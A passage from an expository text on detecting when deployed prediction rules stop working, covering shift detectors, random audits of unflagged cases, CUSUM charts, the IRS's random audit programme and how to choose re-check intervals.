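Another option is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two samples based on a kernel, which is a formula that measures how similar two cases are. The analyst calculates the average similarity between pairs of old cases, pairs of recent cases, and pairs with one of each. If both samples come from the same population, the three averages should be about equal. The squared distance is the sum of the two within-period averages minus twice the average across periods. To set a threshold, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two samples and records how large the distance becomes by chance.

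Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019). They got the best results by comparing an existing classifier's outputs on the two samples. But a test that detects shifts better does not necessarily show whether they do harm.

### Why no test on inputs alone can be enough

In the earlier example, when fraud moved to other payments, the mix of payments stayed the same but the rule's errors became much more costly. That situation has the same P(x) as one in which nothing changed, and differs only in P(y | x).

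Any monitor of inputs calculates some reading T from n recent cases and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. The probability of an alarm,

P(T(x₁, …, xₙ) > c),

depends only on P(x), so it is the same in both worlds. If the bank chooses c to give a false alarm in 5% of months when nothing has changed, the monitor will also raise an alarm in only 5% of months after the fraud has moved. A larger sample or a cleverer formula doesn't help. Neither do the rule's scores and flags, which are calculated from the inputs, or the old labels, which are the same in both worlds.

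The limit applies to the inputs the bank records. If the bank also recorded the age of the recipient's account, the two worlds might look different. The outcomes of flagged payments can also reveal some changes, but not the new fraud in the other example. The inputs would not reveal that fraud either if it resembled honest payments in every recorded respect.

A similar problem can arise when lenders use a model to decide which overdue customers to pursue. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that higher inflation or interest rates can reduce customers' ability to pay while the model's inputs still look stable. Tests that follow newly labelled cases avoid this problem, but someone has to supply the labels.

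### Estimating accuracy from old labels

An organisation can estimate a rule's current accuracy without new labels if it knows what has stayed the same. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) has not changed, so the bank can use *importance weighting*. It gives each old labelled case the weight

P_now(x) / P_old(x).

When the share of foreign payments doubles, each old foreign payment counts twice and each old domestic payment counts 8/9. At approval, errors on foreign payments cost 2,475 units and errors on domestic ones cost 1,305. The estimate is therefore 2 × 2,475 + 8/9 × 1,305 = 6,110 units, which is exactly right. The method fails for kinds of cases missing from the old data, because there is nothing to reweight.

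Under label shift, sensitivity s and the false positive rate f have not changed. The share of cases flagged is r = πs + (1 − π)f, which gives the current prevalence:

π = (r − f) / (s − f).

The table uses the values from approval, s = 80% and f = 2%.

| What changed | Flagged per 100,000 | Estimated prevalence | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much fraud | 2,390 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| More foreign payments | 4,110 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
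| Fraud moves to other payments | 2,780 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| New fraud that the rule misses | 2,780 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Only the first row meets the assumption. In the third row, the estimated prevalence is right by coincidence, but the bank would still believe its rule catches 80% of fraud when it catches 50%.

Other methods rely on the model's own confidence scores. If the scores are still calibrated, the average score of the flagged payments is an estimate of precision, but a shift can destroy calibration.

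Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show that the implications of a shift depend heavily on its cause. In their example, a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and its users' recorded activity falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those users' behaviour has not changed.

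The researchers simulated each cause and tried two estimation methods. Importance weighting assumes that the users changed. Optimal transport, as they used it, pairs each recent case with an old one and copies its label, which assumes that only the records changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

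| Cause of the lower activity | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, both methods gave worse estimates than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether each match succeeded. An engineer can then reproduce a known fault on old labelled data and use importance weighting only for the change in the users. This usually gave better estimates, but the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method full information about them.

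In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of users leaving nearly doubled that week, for reasons the study did not establish. The labels that would have revealed the fall took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed match affected many users, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little.

### Eight supply-chain models during COVID-19

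*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested whether standard detectors could indicate how much harm a real shift had done. It used *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For example, a model assigns probabilities to the 137 payment terms that an order might have, and the method lists the most likely terms until their combined probability reaches a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off on labelled cases so that about 90% of the lists contain the right answer. That share is called the *coverage*. The method guarantees the target coverage only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

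Lee trained models for eight tasks on supply-chain records from before February 2020, set the cut-offs on records from February to July 2020, and tested the models on later records. The PSI, the classifier test and MMD all detected a shift in every task. But coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, and the detectors' readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of the fall.

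These detectors had little chance to do better. Lee counted any PSI above 0.002 as a shift, though the usual threshold is fifty times higher. The classifier told the periods apart with more than 99.9% accuracy in every task, so its readings hardly varied. With only eight tasks, the true correlation could also be much higher than 0.19.

A comparison of the five tasks based on sales orders is more convincing. The same three of six inputs had shifted in all five tasks, but the losses were very different.

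| Task | Coverage before | Coverage after | Importance of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Delivery terms | 95.5% | 87.0% | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |

A detector that looks only at the inputs cannot distinguish these tasks, because the harm depends on how each model uses the inputs.

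The last column contains a better predictor. Lee used SHAP, a method that measures how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, to calculate the most important input's share of the total contribution. Across the eight tasks, this share had a correlation of 0.833 with the loss of coverage. A model that depends heavily on one input can fail badly when that input takes unfamiliar values.

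The correlation was 0.853 after Lee added eight tasks from other fields. However, four of these had no real shift, so their models would probably have kept their coverage anyway. The predictor worked best for LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, while the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. Because the analyst calculates the predictor before deployment, they can use it to identify a fragile model but not to tell when a shift has happened. In a comparison within 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, none of the eight tasks lost more than two points.

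In the three tasks with the largest losses, the models' confidence rose as coverage fell sharply. An organisation that used confidence to estimate accuracy would have been falsely reassured.

### Disagreement among models that fit the old data

Some newer methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to do harm. Suppose a hospital trains several models on patients aged 18 to 52, and all of them predict deaths about equally well. If they also agree about patients over 85, the old data may be enough to determine the predictions for that group, but if they disagree, at least some of the models must be wrong, possibly including the one the hospital chose.

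Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into an algorithm called D3M:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The average of their predictions is the model that goes into use.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of old cases that the model did not train on and samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. The program records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model in use, then repeats this for 1,000 batches.
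3. **Monitor.** The program calculates the same figure for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the figure is among the top tenth of the old ones.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches every model with a low enough error on the old data. With enough training data, its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the largest disagreement is greater than before, it also detects a harmful shift with high probability, given enough new cases. If not, the detection rate stays near the false alarm rate however many cases arrive.

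The guarantees assume two classes and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels, so they don't cover fraud that moves to other payments. Under these guarantees, a shift also counts as harmless only if no well-fitting model disagrees more on the new cases. The hospital can therefore get a false alarm if the model in use remains accurate but others start to disagree with it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets with shifts they knew reduced accuracy. In the first, a heart disease model was used at hospitals in other places. In the second, a newly collected set of everyday photographs replaced the original set. In the third, a model that finds cancer in lymph node images was used at a new hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm from batches of 50 new cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and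 trains further models during monitoring.

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The disagreement methods were more consistent, although the simple classifier test did best on heart disease. D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets with 200 cases, but only 38% for heart disease and 40% for the photographs with 10 cases.

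These figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in the test. A hospital can't tune a monitor to a shift that has not happened yet. Nguyen and colleagues also kept only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, but a hospital could check that too before using the monitor.

They then used records from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected it.

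### What an alarm justifies

A monitor is also a decision rule, with its own sensitivity and precision. Suppose a harmful change affects a bank's payment rule in 10 months out of 100. The monitor raises an alarm in 6 of those months and in 18 of the other 90. The chance of a harmful change is then 25% in months with an alarm and about 5% in months without one, compared with 10% overall.

When only 25% of alarms are real, an alarm justifies finding out what changed and labelling some current payments, but withdrawing the rule would be rash. Sometimes the cause is obvious without labels, as when a column suddenly contains only zeros, and an engineer can repair the data at once. Otherwise the alarm is a reason to re-check the rule, because the alarm alone can't show whether the rule still works.

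Months without an alarm are harder to judge. If the bank labels payments only after an alarm, it will discover the six harmful changes the monitor detected but none of the four it missed. The bank then has only selective labels for evaluating the monitor, as it does for evaluating the rule.

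## Checking a random sample of the cases the rule passed over

To find out what both the rule and the monitor miss, the bank has to label some payments that neither selected. In a *random audit*, it draws these payments by chance from all those the rule let through, and investigators check each one as if the rule had flagged it.

### Why a random draw works

The correction for verification bias has to assume that labels are missing at random, and a random audit guarantees that they are. Random selection does not depend on whether a payment is fraudulent, or on anything an investigator noticed but did not record. The audit also gives every payment some chance of being labeled, a condition called overlap.

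Let q_i be the chance that payment i gets a label, and let y_i be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The bank estimates the total number of frauds by adding up, over all the labelled payments,

Σ y_i / q_i.

A fraudulent payment enters this sum with probability q_i and, when it does, counts as 1/q_i frauds, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or inverse probability weighting. Corbin and colleagues used the same weights in their simulation of withheld alerts.

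The bank investigates every flagged payment, so q = 1 for these. If it also checks a random 1,000 of the 97,220 payments that the rule let through, each sampled payment counts as 97.22 payments. Suppose the new kind of fraud has arrived and the sample contains 12 frauds. The bank then estimates that the rule missed 12 × 97.22 = 1,167 frauds, close to the true 1,180. The rule caught 820, so its estimated sensitivity is 820 / (820 + 1,167), or 41%.

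Twelve is a small number, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 29% to 58%. After a year of such samples, it would narrow to about 37% to 45%. With only the labels of the flagged payments, the sensitivity could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 100%.

The estimate also depends on getting a correct label for every payment in the sample. If fraud victims are less likely than other cardholders to answer the phone, the bank has selective labels again.

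### How many payments to check

Before the new fraud starts, 200 of the 97,220 payments let through each month are fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about two frauds. After the new fraud starts, it contains about 12. The bank can set an alarm at a number of frauds that a sample would rarely reach by chance in a normal month. The table shows the results for four sample sizes.

| Payments checked per month | Alarm at | False alarms, share of normal months | New fraud caught in first month | Extra reviews |
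|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 frauds | 0.2% | 36% | 9% |
| 500 | 5 frauds | 0.4% | 72% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 7 frauds | 0.5% | 96% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 11 frauds | 0.3% | 99.9% | 72% |

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the missed frauds are and very little on how many payments the bank handles. A bank with a tenth as many payments would still need about 1,000 checks a month for the same chance of detection, even though its rule would flag only 278 payments.

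In about 13% of normal months, the sample of 1,000 contains no fraud, but the rule may still have missed some. If a share p of the payments is fraudulent, the chance that n random payments are all honest is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after n draws without a bad case, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad cases is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

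If all 1,000 payments in the sample are honest, the limit is 0.3%, or about 292 missed frauds. If the rule caught 800, its sensitivity is at least 73%. With a sample of only 40 payments, all honest, the limit is 7.5%, and the sensitivity could be as low as 10%. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the bank would need to check about 30,000 payments and find no fraud.

### Checking more payments near the threshold

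Using the rule's scores to choose the sample can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 10,000 of the payments let through scored just below the threshold, and 160 of the 200 missed frauds are among them. The other 87,220 payments contain only 40. The bank randomly draws 200 payments from the high-scoring group, giving each a weight of 50, and 300 from the low-scoring group, giving each a weight of about 291. These 500 labels estimate the number of missed frauds about as precisely as 1,000 labels drawn evenly from all the payments let through.

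This saving depends on the old pattern of misses. The rule cannot distinguish the new frauds from honest payments, so about 880 of the 980 it misses fall in the low-scoring group. The weighted estimate is still right on average, but each fraud found in that group adds 291 to it, which makes it slightly less precise than an estimate from 500 payments drawn evenly.

If the bank had checked only payments near the threshold, it would have seen the missed frauds there rise from 160 to about 260, but not the rise in the total from 200 to 1,180. The bank therefore has to keep checking low-scoring payments even if it finds no fraud among them for months.

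Computer scientists call the choice of which cases to label *active learning*. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work which found that labeling cases near the boundary between two classes helps a model adapt to changes close to that boundary, but labeling random cases is better for detecting changes far from it.

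Carcillo and colleagues describe a system that can reserve some of its daily alerts for exploration. It can also add unchecked payments to its training data, labelled as genuine. Fraud is so rare that this label is nearly always right for a payment chosen at random, but assuming that a payment is genuine cannot reveal a new fraud.

### Choosing between rules with few labels

If the bank has a possible replacement for its rule, it needs fewer labels to choose between the two than to measure how accurate each one is. If the rules treat 99,000 of 100,000 payments alike, the bank only needs to label payments from the other 1,000 to find out which rule is better.

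*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers that can make their predictions in several ways. Its system, PORTAL, compares these methods on each batch of images and collects labels that could change which method is ahead. It stops when the remaining labels cannot change the choice, or when the possible gain in accuracy is too small to justify another label. PORTAL also reuses old labels and periodically checks whether they are still valid.

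On one set of corrupted images, PORTAL classified about 79.3% correctly using 612 labels, while another way of choosing labels needed 7,065 to reach 79.2%. However, a fixed method that used no labels reached about 79.7%, so the labels brought no benefit there. PORTAL was more useful when images arrived grouped by class. A fixed method that had worked well with other orders then fell to 22.6%. PORTAL's labels prevented that drop, but its accuracy of 51.3% was only slightly better than the unchanged model's 50.9%.

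Labels chosen this way also do not show how many mistakes the rules share. If the bank's current rule and its replacement both miss a new kind of fraud, they agree on the fraudulent payments, so the bank has no reason to check them.

A biased choice of labels can be worse than having few labels. Let Δ be the better rule's true advantage in accuracy, b the bias from the way the bank chooses cases, σ the standard deviation of a single comparison and m the number of labels. In a model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the chance of choosing the worse rule is

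Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose the better rule is two percentage points more accurate, but the choice of cases makes it look one point less accurate, and σ is 0.3. The bank then chooses the worse rule 63% of the time with 100 labels, 85% of the time with 1,000 and almost every time with 10,000.

### Adding up evidence over several months

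An alarm based on a single month's count is slow to detect small changes. If the missed frauds doubled from 200 to 400, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about four of them. The count would reach seven and trigger the alarm in only 12% of months, so the bank would wait about eight months on average.

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from several months. The bank chooses a reference value between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 3. Each month, it adds the difference between the new count x_t and 3 to a running total, which cannot fall below zero:

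S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 3).

The bank raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. With h = 6, monthly counts of 4, 5, 2, 6 and 4 give totals of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 6. The alarm sounds in the fifth month, although no single count reached seven.

The table compares the two kinds of alarm, assuming that the CUSUM total is at zero when the change happens.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if misses double | New fraud caught in first month |
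|---|---|---|---|
| Seven frauds in one month | 16 years | 8.1 months | 96% |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 13 years | 4.8 months | 92% |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 27 years | 5.7 months | 85% |

Raising h from 5 to 6 doubles the time between false alarms but adds about a month to the delay. With h = 6, the chart has fewer false alarms than the single-month alarm and detects the doubling sooner, but it is slightly slower to detect the large change.

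If the bank runs a CUSUM chart for long enough, it will eventually get a false alarm, as it will if it repeats an ordinary statistical test every month. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 46%.

An *always-valid* sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, however often the bank looks at the result. In one version, the bank keeps a score that starts at 1. After checking each payment, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result if misses have doubled, divided by its probability if they have not. Each fraud doubles the score, and each honest payment reduces it by about 0.2%. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the bank can raise an alarm as soon as it does. If misses had already doubled when the test began, the alarm would take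 about four months to come.

The test is much slower if the change comes late, because the score shrinks while nothing is wrong. After two normal years, the score would typically be about one four-millionth. If misses doubled then, the test would need about two more years to detect the change. The bank can restart the test each time it renews the rule's approval, but every restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM total is essentially the logarithm of the same score, with a floor at zero that prevents this long decline.

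### The US tax authority's random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) built its main rule for choosing whom to audit from random audits. *IRS' Plans to Measure Tax Compliance Can Be Improved* (1993), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the programme, which began in 1962. Examiners checked every line of a random sample of tax returns, usually about 50,000 individual returns every three years. The IRS used the results to develop its discriminant function (DIF) formulas, which give a high score to returns where an audit is likely to change the tax due.

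The IRS has used the formulas since 1969. Its ordinary audits mostly cover suspicious returns, so the random audits supplied the missing data on whether the rest were accurate. The IRS also used them to estimate how much tax people failed to report.

By 1991, the IRS wanted the programme to be cheaper, less intrusive and faster. People who had done nothing wrong had to produce records to support their returns, and the examiners' checksheet contained 367 questions. According to the IRS, these audits usually took twice as long as regular ones. Planning for the study of 1988 returns began in July 1987, but the first returns scored with the new formulas did not arrive until 1993.

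GAO agreed about the delay but rejected most of the other criticism. The 1988 study cost $83 million directly, less than 1% of the IRS's audit budget over the same years. The IRS estimated that it also lost $142 million because its examiners could have audited more suspicious returns instead. The study covered 54,000 of 104 million taxpayers, and those selected had to answer fewer than 35 of the 367 questions on average. The IRS had considered compensating them by paying for their time or waiving penalties. Waiving every penalty would have cost less than $11 million.

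The IRS also proposed reducing the sample to 25,000 returns. GAO calculated that this would raise the margin of error for a typical line on the return from 7.5% to 11%. The IRS expected the smaller sample to let it build effective formulas for only three of its ten classes of return.

The IRS tried and failed three times in the 1990s to carry out a new study, according to Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*. The largest would have covered about 153,000 returns for tax year 1994, including those of companies and partnerships. GAO's *Alternative Strategies to Obtain Compliance Data* (1996) gives an estimated cost of $558 million for staff and $1,452 million in revenue lost from other audits. Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers opposed the study, and the IRS postponed it indefinitely in October 1995, citing its budget. The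 formulas based on 1988 returns therefore stayed in use from January 1993 until the end of 2005, when the data were 17 years old.

GAO's *New Compliance Research Effort Is on Track, but Important Work Remains* (2002) reports that 46% of audits led to no change in the tax due in the year before the IRS introduced the formulas. For returns filed in 1994, about 19% of formula-selected audits led to no change. The share rose to 24% for 1998 returns, and the IRS projected 27% for returns filed in 2005. The formulas' precision had therefore fallen from about 81% to 76%.

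An earlier count casts some doubt on this decline. GAO's *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999) covers only face-to-face audits of taxpayers' books and records. Among those selected by formula, the share that ended with no change was 27% for returns received in 1992 and 1993, and 25% for those received in 1994. If 25% is the right starting point, the formulas had hardly deteriorated by 1998. The average extra tax per audit also rose by 24% between 1992 and 1994, without adjusting for inflation. These figures cover only returns that the IRS chose to audit, so they do not show how much misreporting the formulas missed.

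According to GAO's *IRS Is Implementing the National Research Program as Planned* (2003), random audits resumed in November 2002, covering returns for tax year 2001. To spare taxpayers, examiners first checked each return against information the IRS already had, for example from employers and banks. The IRS expected to accept about 8,000 of 49,000 returns without contacting anyone, but it accepted about 2,900 of 46,007, and 89% went to a face-to-face audit. Bennett gives several reasons, including that the final sample had more complex, higher-income returns. The IRS weighted the results to represent all taxpayers, as the bank does when it checks more payments near the threshold.

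The study found that people had reported 92.4% of the tax they owed, compared with 93.2% in 1988, counting only misreporting that the examiners detected. Bennett suggests that this was a real but modest decline. The difference is hard to interpret because the IRS had also changed its method. When it audited a small additional sample in much the same way as before, the two methods' results differed by slightly more than two percentage points, which is more than the apparent decline since 1988.

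The IRS introduced new formulas based on this study in January 2006. The inspector general who oversees the IRS found that audits selected with the new formulas were becoming more productive overall (TIGTA, 2009). But audits by revenue agents, who visit taxpayers and handle complex cases, had generally been more productive in several of the years just before the change than after it. The inspector general suggested that the IRS could improve how it screened returns before sending them to these agents. The comparison therefore does not clearly show how much the new data helped.

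The IRS then moved to smaller, repeated studies. The series began with about 13,000 randomly chosen returns for 2006, according to *New IRS Program May Send You to the Auditor* (Physician's Money Digest, 2007).

Since then, the IRS's audit and collection staff has fallen from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the trade publication CFO Brew. New audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

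It is unclear how much these cuts have affected the random audits, which also need examiners. IRS head Frank Bisignano told lawmakers the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently. If the IRS audits only the returns it targets, it cannot tell how much misreporting the new targeting misses.

The available figures do not show whether the targeting has improved. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* reports that the staff cuts seemed to be increasing the number of audits that ended with no change. That could mean the IRS is choosing the wrong returns, but overworked examiners may also be closing cases before they find anything. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that Treasury officials point to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. But audits often take years, so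 some of this revenue may come from audits that began before the cuts.

### When a random check costs too much or does harm

Carcillo and colleagues argue that choosing all checks at random is impractical for a real fraud detection system, because it would then catch fraud no better than chance. This is a good reason to keep checking the flagged payments, but the bank can also check a random sample of the rest.

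Suppose each check costs the bank one unit, the same as a false alarm. Checking 1,000 payments a month then costs 1,000 units. The new fraud raises the cost of errors by 8,800 units a month, so a year of undetected fraud costs as much as almost nine years of checks. If the bank can stop the fraud once it finds it, the checks are worth their cost even if such a fraud appears only once every few years.

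A bank with a tenth as many payments would lose only 880 units a month to the same kind of fraud, less than the 1,000 checks would cost. That bank could check 100 payments a month instead and use a CUSUM chart to accumulate the evidence. It would detect the fraud later, but the delay would cost less.

Checks can also burden innocent people. GAO responded that random tax audits may reduce the total burden, because better formulas send fewer auditors to honest taxpayers. A rough calculation supports this only weakly. About half of the 54,000 people in the 1988 study, or 27,000, had fully complied. If the IRS repeated the study every three years, that would average 9,000 compliant people a year. In the early 1990s, the formulas selected about 210,000 face-to-face audits a year. If outdated formulas raised the share of those audits that result in no change by five percentage points, about 10,500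 more people a year would go through a needless audit, which is only slightly more than the 9,000 burdened by the study.

The two burdens are therefore similar, even if a new study would prevent the whole five-point rise. The random audits also took longer. In 2002, the IRS commissioner promised that updated formulas would mean at least 15,000 fewer audits, according to the tax publisher CCH, but this was a forecast. Finding out what the formulas miss is a stronger reason to audit taxpayers at random than sparing honest people from audits.

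The harm of checking a case the rule passed over depends on how the label is obtained. When a hospital looks for sepsis in patients without an alert, nobody loses any care, and some patients may get treatment sooner. The Michigan researchers needed only existing records. But a biopsy can injure a healthy person, so a hospital could not justify doing one on a random sample of people with normal scans. It could follow those people over time or use a safer test, but the labels would be less reliable.

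Testing for false alarms is often more dangerous, because it means not acting on some of the flagged cases. A lender can limit the damage by making only small loans to a few of the applicants its rule flags. A hospital that withheld sepsis alerts at random could cause deaths, and a court that released defendants at random could put other people in danger. If it is unclear whether acting on a flag helps, an institution may be able to justify a controlled trial with consent and rules for stopping early. Otherwise, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a comparison of lenient and strict judges, which gives a less certain answer.

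Sometimes an institution can observe the outcome of a rejected case without accepting it. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, proposes doing this for software that trades crypto-tokens and rejects most of those it considers. A separate program records the price of each rejected token at set times afterwards. The method relies on the token's price continuing to move whether or not the software trades it, so it would not work for rejected loan applications. Even for tokens, the recorded prices don't show exactly what the trader would have earned, since a purchase might itself have moved the price.

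Kamat's published data show how easily selection can return. They cover 2,997 rejections of 457 tokens over about nine days, but only 49% have a matching outcome. In October 2026, Kamat added a correction saying that the program had not followed the planned schedule. It had recorded prices every ten minutes for at most a day, and it had stopped tracking a rejection if the software rejected the same token again. About a quarter of the rejections happened before the program recorded its first price. The share of rejections with an outcome therefore differed between the software's filters for reasons unrelated to how well they worked. A trader who compared the filters using only the matched outcomes could again draw the wrong conclusion from selective labels.

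## When to re-check: schedules, triggers and expiring approvals

A bank can use random audits to find out how much fraud its rule misses, but every audit takes investigators' time. In other fields, a re-check can mean following patients for months or waiting a year to see which loans default. An organisation therefore has to decide when a re-check is worth the time. It can re-check at a fixed interval, wait for an event such as an alarm, or let the approval lapse unless someone renews it.

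### How the three designs fail

| | Fixed interval | Event trigger | Expiring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | A date | An alarm, an incident, a new population or a changed component | The approaching end date |
| If nobody acts | The rule keeps running and the check is overdue | The rule keeps running and nothing is overdue | The rule loses its authority |
| What the design misses | Faults between two checks | Changes that cause no recognised event | Faults before the end date, and any that a careless renewal overlooks |

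When checks happen at fixed intervals, a fault that appears just after one check lasts until the next. Brecker and colleagues mention a machine-learning model at the grocery delivery company Instacart whose accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's shopping habits. Instacart would have discovered the drop ten months late if it had relied on a check every January. A yearly check can also miss the same fault every time. If a model's errors follow the seasons, as some did in the tests by Vela and colleagues, a company that checks it each summer on that summer's cases never learns how it performs in winter.

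A trigger can start a check much sooner, but only after an event that someone has listed in advance and can recognise. Some assessment methods require a precise description of the environment where the test took place, and any change to that environment then requires a new assessment. This works when a hospital starts using its model in a new clinic, because somebody has to decide to do so. It works less well when the change is gradual. The property company Zillow used an algorithm that overestimated house values because it had not been adjusted to a changing market. According to Brecker and colleagues, Zillow noticed the drift late, lost $304 million and closed the home-buying service in November 2021. The new kind of fraud in the earlier example might never trigger a check, since every figure the bank could see looked normal.

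Someone also has to respond to the trigger. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that process personal data, calls monitoring useless without a plan for responding to the results. Some software can start retraining a model automatically when an alarm goes off. Retraining may restore the model's accuracy, but it also replaces the approved rule, so the new version needs its own validation.

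An expiring approval protects against forgotten reviews, because the rule stops applying unless someone renews it. Whether that helps depends on what happens without the rule. If a stored permission for a coding agent's command lapses, the agent asks the user again. If the bank's payment rule lapses, the bank no longer stops any fraud. Even after the new fraud arrived, the faulty rule still saved the bank 5,420 units a month, because errors cost 12,580 units with the rule and fraud would have cost 18,000 without it. An end date for this rule makes sense only with a fallback, such as a simpler rule that the bank has already tested.

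An end date also forces a decision without ensuring that anyone examines the evidence. A committee with forty approvals to renew in one meeting may sign them all without checking whether the evidence still supports them.

### How long the interval should be

Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of r a year, each one costs L a year until somebody finds it, and a check costs c. Checking every T years costs c/T a year. A fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next check finds it. The total yearly cost is

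C(T) = c/T + rLT/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + rL/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (rL)).

If a check costs $20,000, a fault arises every two years on average, and an undetected fault costs $1 million a year, then T = √0.08 ≈ 0.283 years. The organisation should check about every 3.4 months.

| Interval | Checks, per year | Undetected faults, per year | Total |
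|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $240,000 | $21,000 | $261,000 |
| 2 months | $120,000 | $42,000 | $162,000 |
| 3.4 months | $71,000 | $71,000 | $141,000 |
| 6 months | $40,000 | $125,000 | $165,000 |
| 12 months | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |

The total changes slowly near its lowest point. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. This matters because organisations rarely know r. If an organisation thinks faults are four times as rare as they are, the formula doubles its interval, which raises the total by that same 25%. An interval four times as long as the best one more than doubles the total.

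For the bank, the formula supports less frequent audits than the monthly ones in the earlier example. A sample of 1,000 payments costs 1,000 units, and the new fraud costs 8,800 units a month. If such a fraud appears once every three years, the best interval between audits is about 2.9 months. But the calculation covers only large, sudden changes, and monthly samples also let the bank accumulate evidence about smaller ones.

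The formula comes from inspecting equipment that can fail without any outward sign. A jammed emergency valve looks like a working one until someone needs it, so engineers operate the valve at regular intervals to see whether it moves, which they call a proof test. If such faults arise at a rate of λ and engineers test every T years, the valve is out of order for about λT/2 of the time. Multiplying this by L gives the second term of the cost. The mathematicians Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan worked out optimal checking times for hidden failures in 1963. A rule whose misses nobody sees is similar to the valve. Engineers can estimate λ from thousands of valves of the same type, but a bank may have only one payment rule and a handful of past faults, so its value for r is largely a guess.

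### When a check can miss the fault

So far, every check has found every fault. Suppose instead that each check has a 50% chance of finding a fault that is present, independently of earlier checks. A fault then survives one extra interval on average, so it lasts 3T/2 instead of T/2. The yearly cost becomes c/T + 3rLT/2, and the best interval is

T = √(2c / (3rL)),

or about two months. The lowest possible cost rises from $141,000 to $245,000 a year.

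A check can also miss half of all faults because they are of a kind it never finds. The best interval then lengthens to 4.8 months, because each check has less to find. For example, a bank that re-checks only flagged payments should add a random sample of unflagged ones instead of repeating the same check more often. The organisation therefore needs to know why its check misses faults before it shortens the interval.

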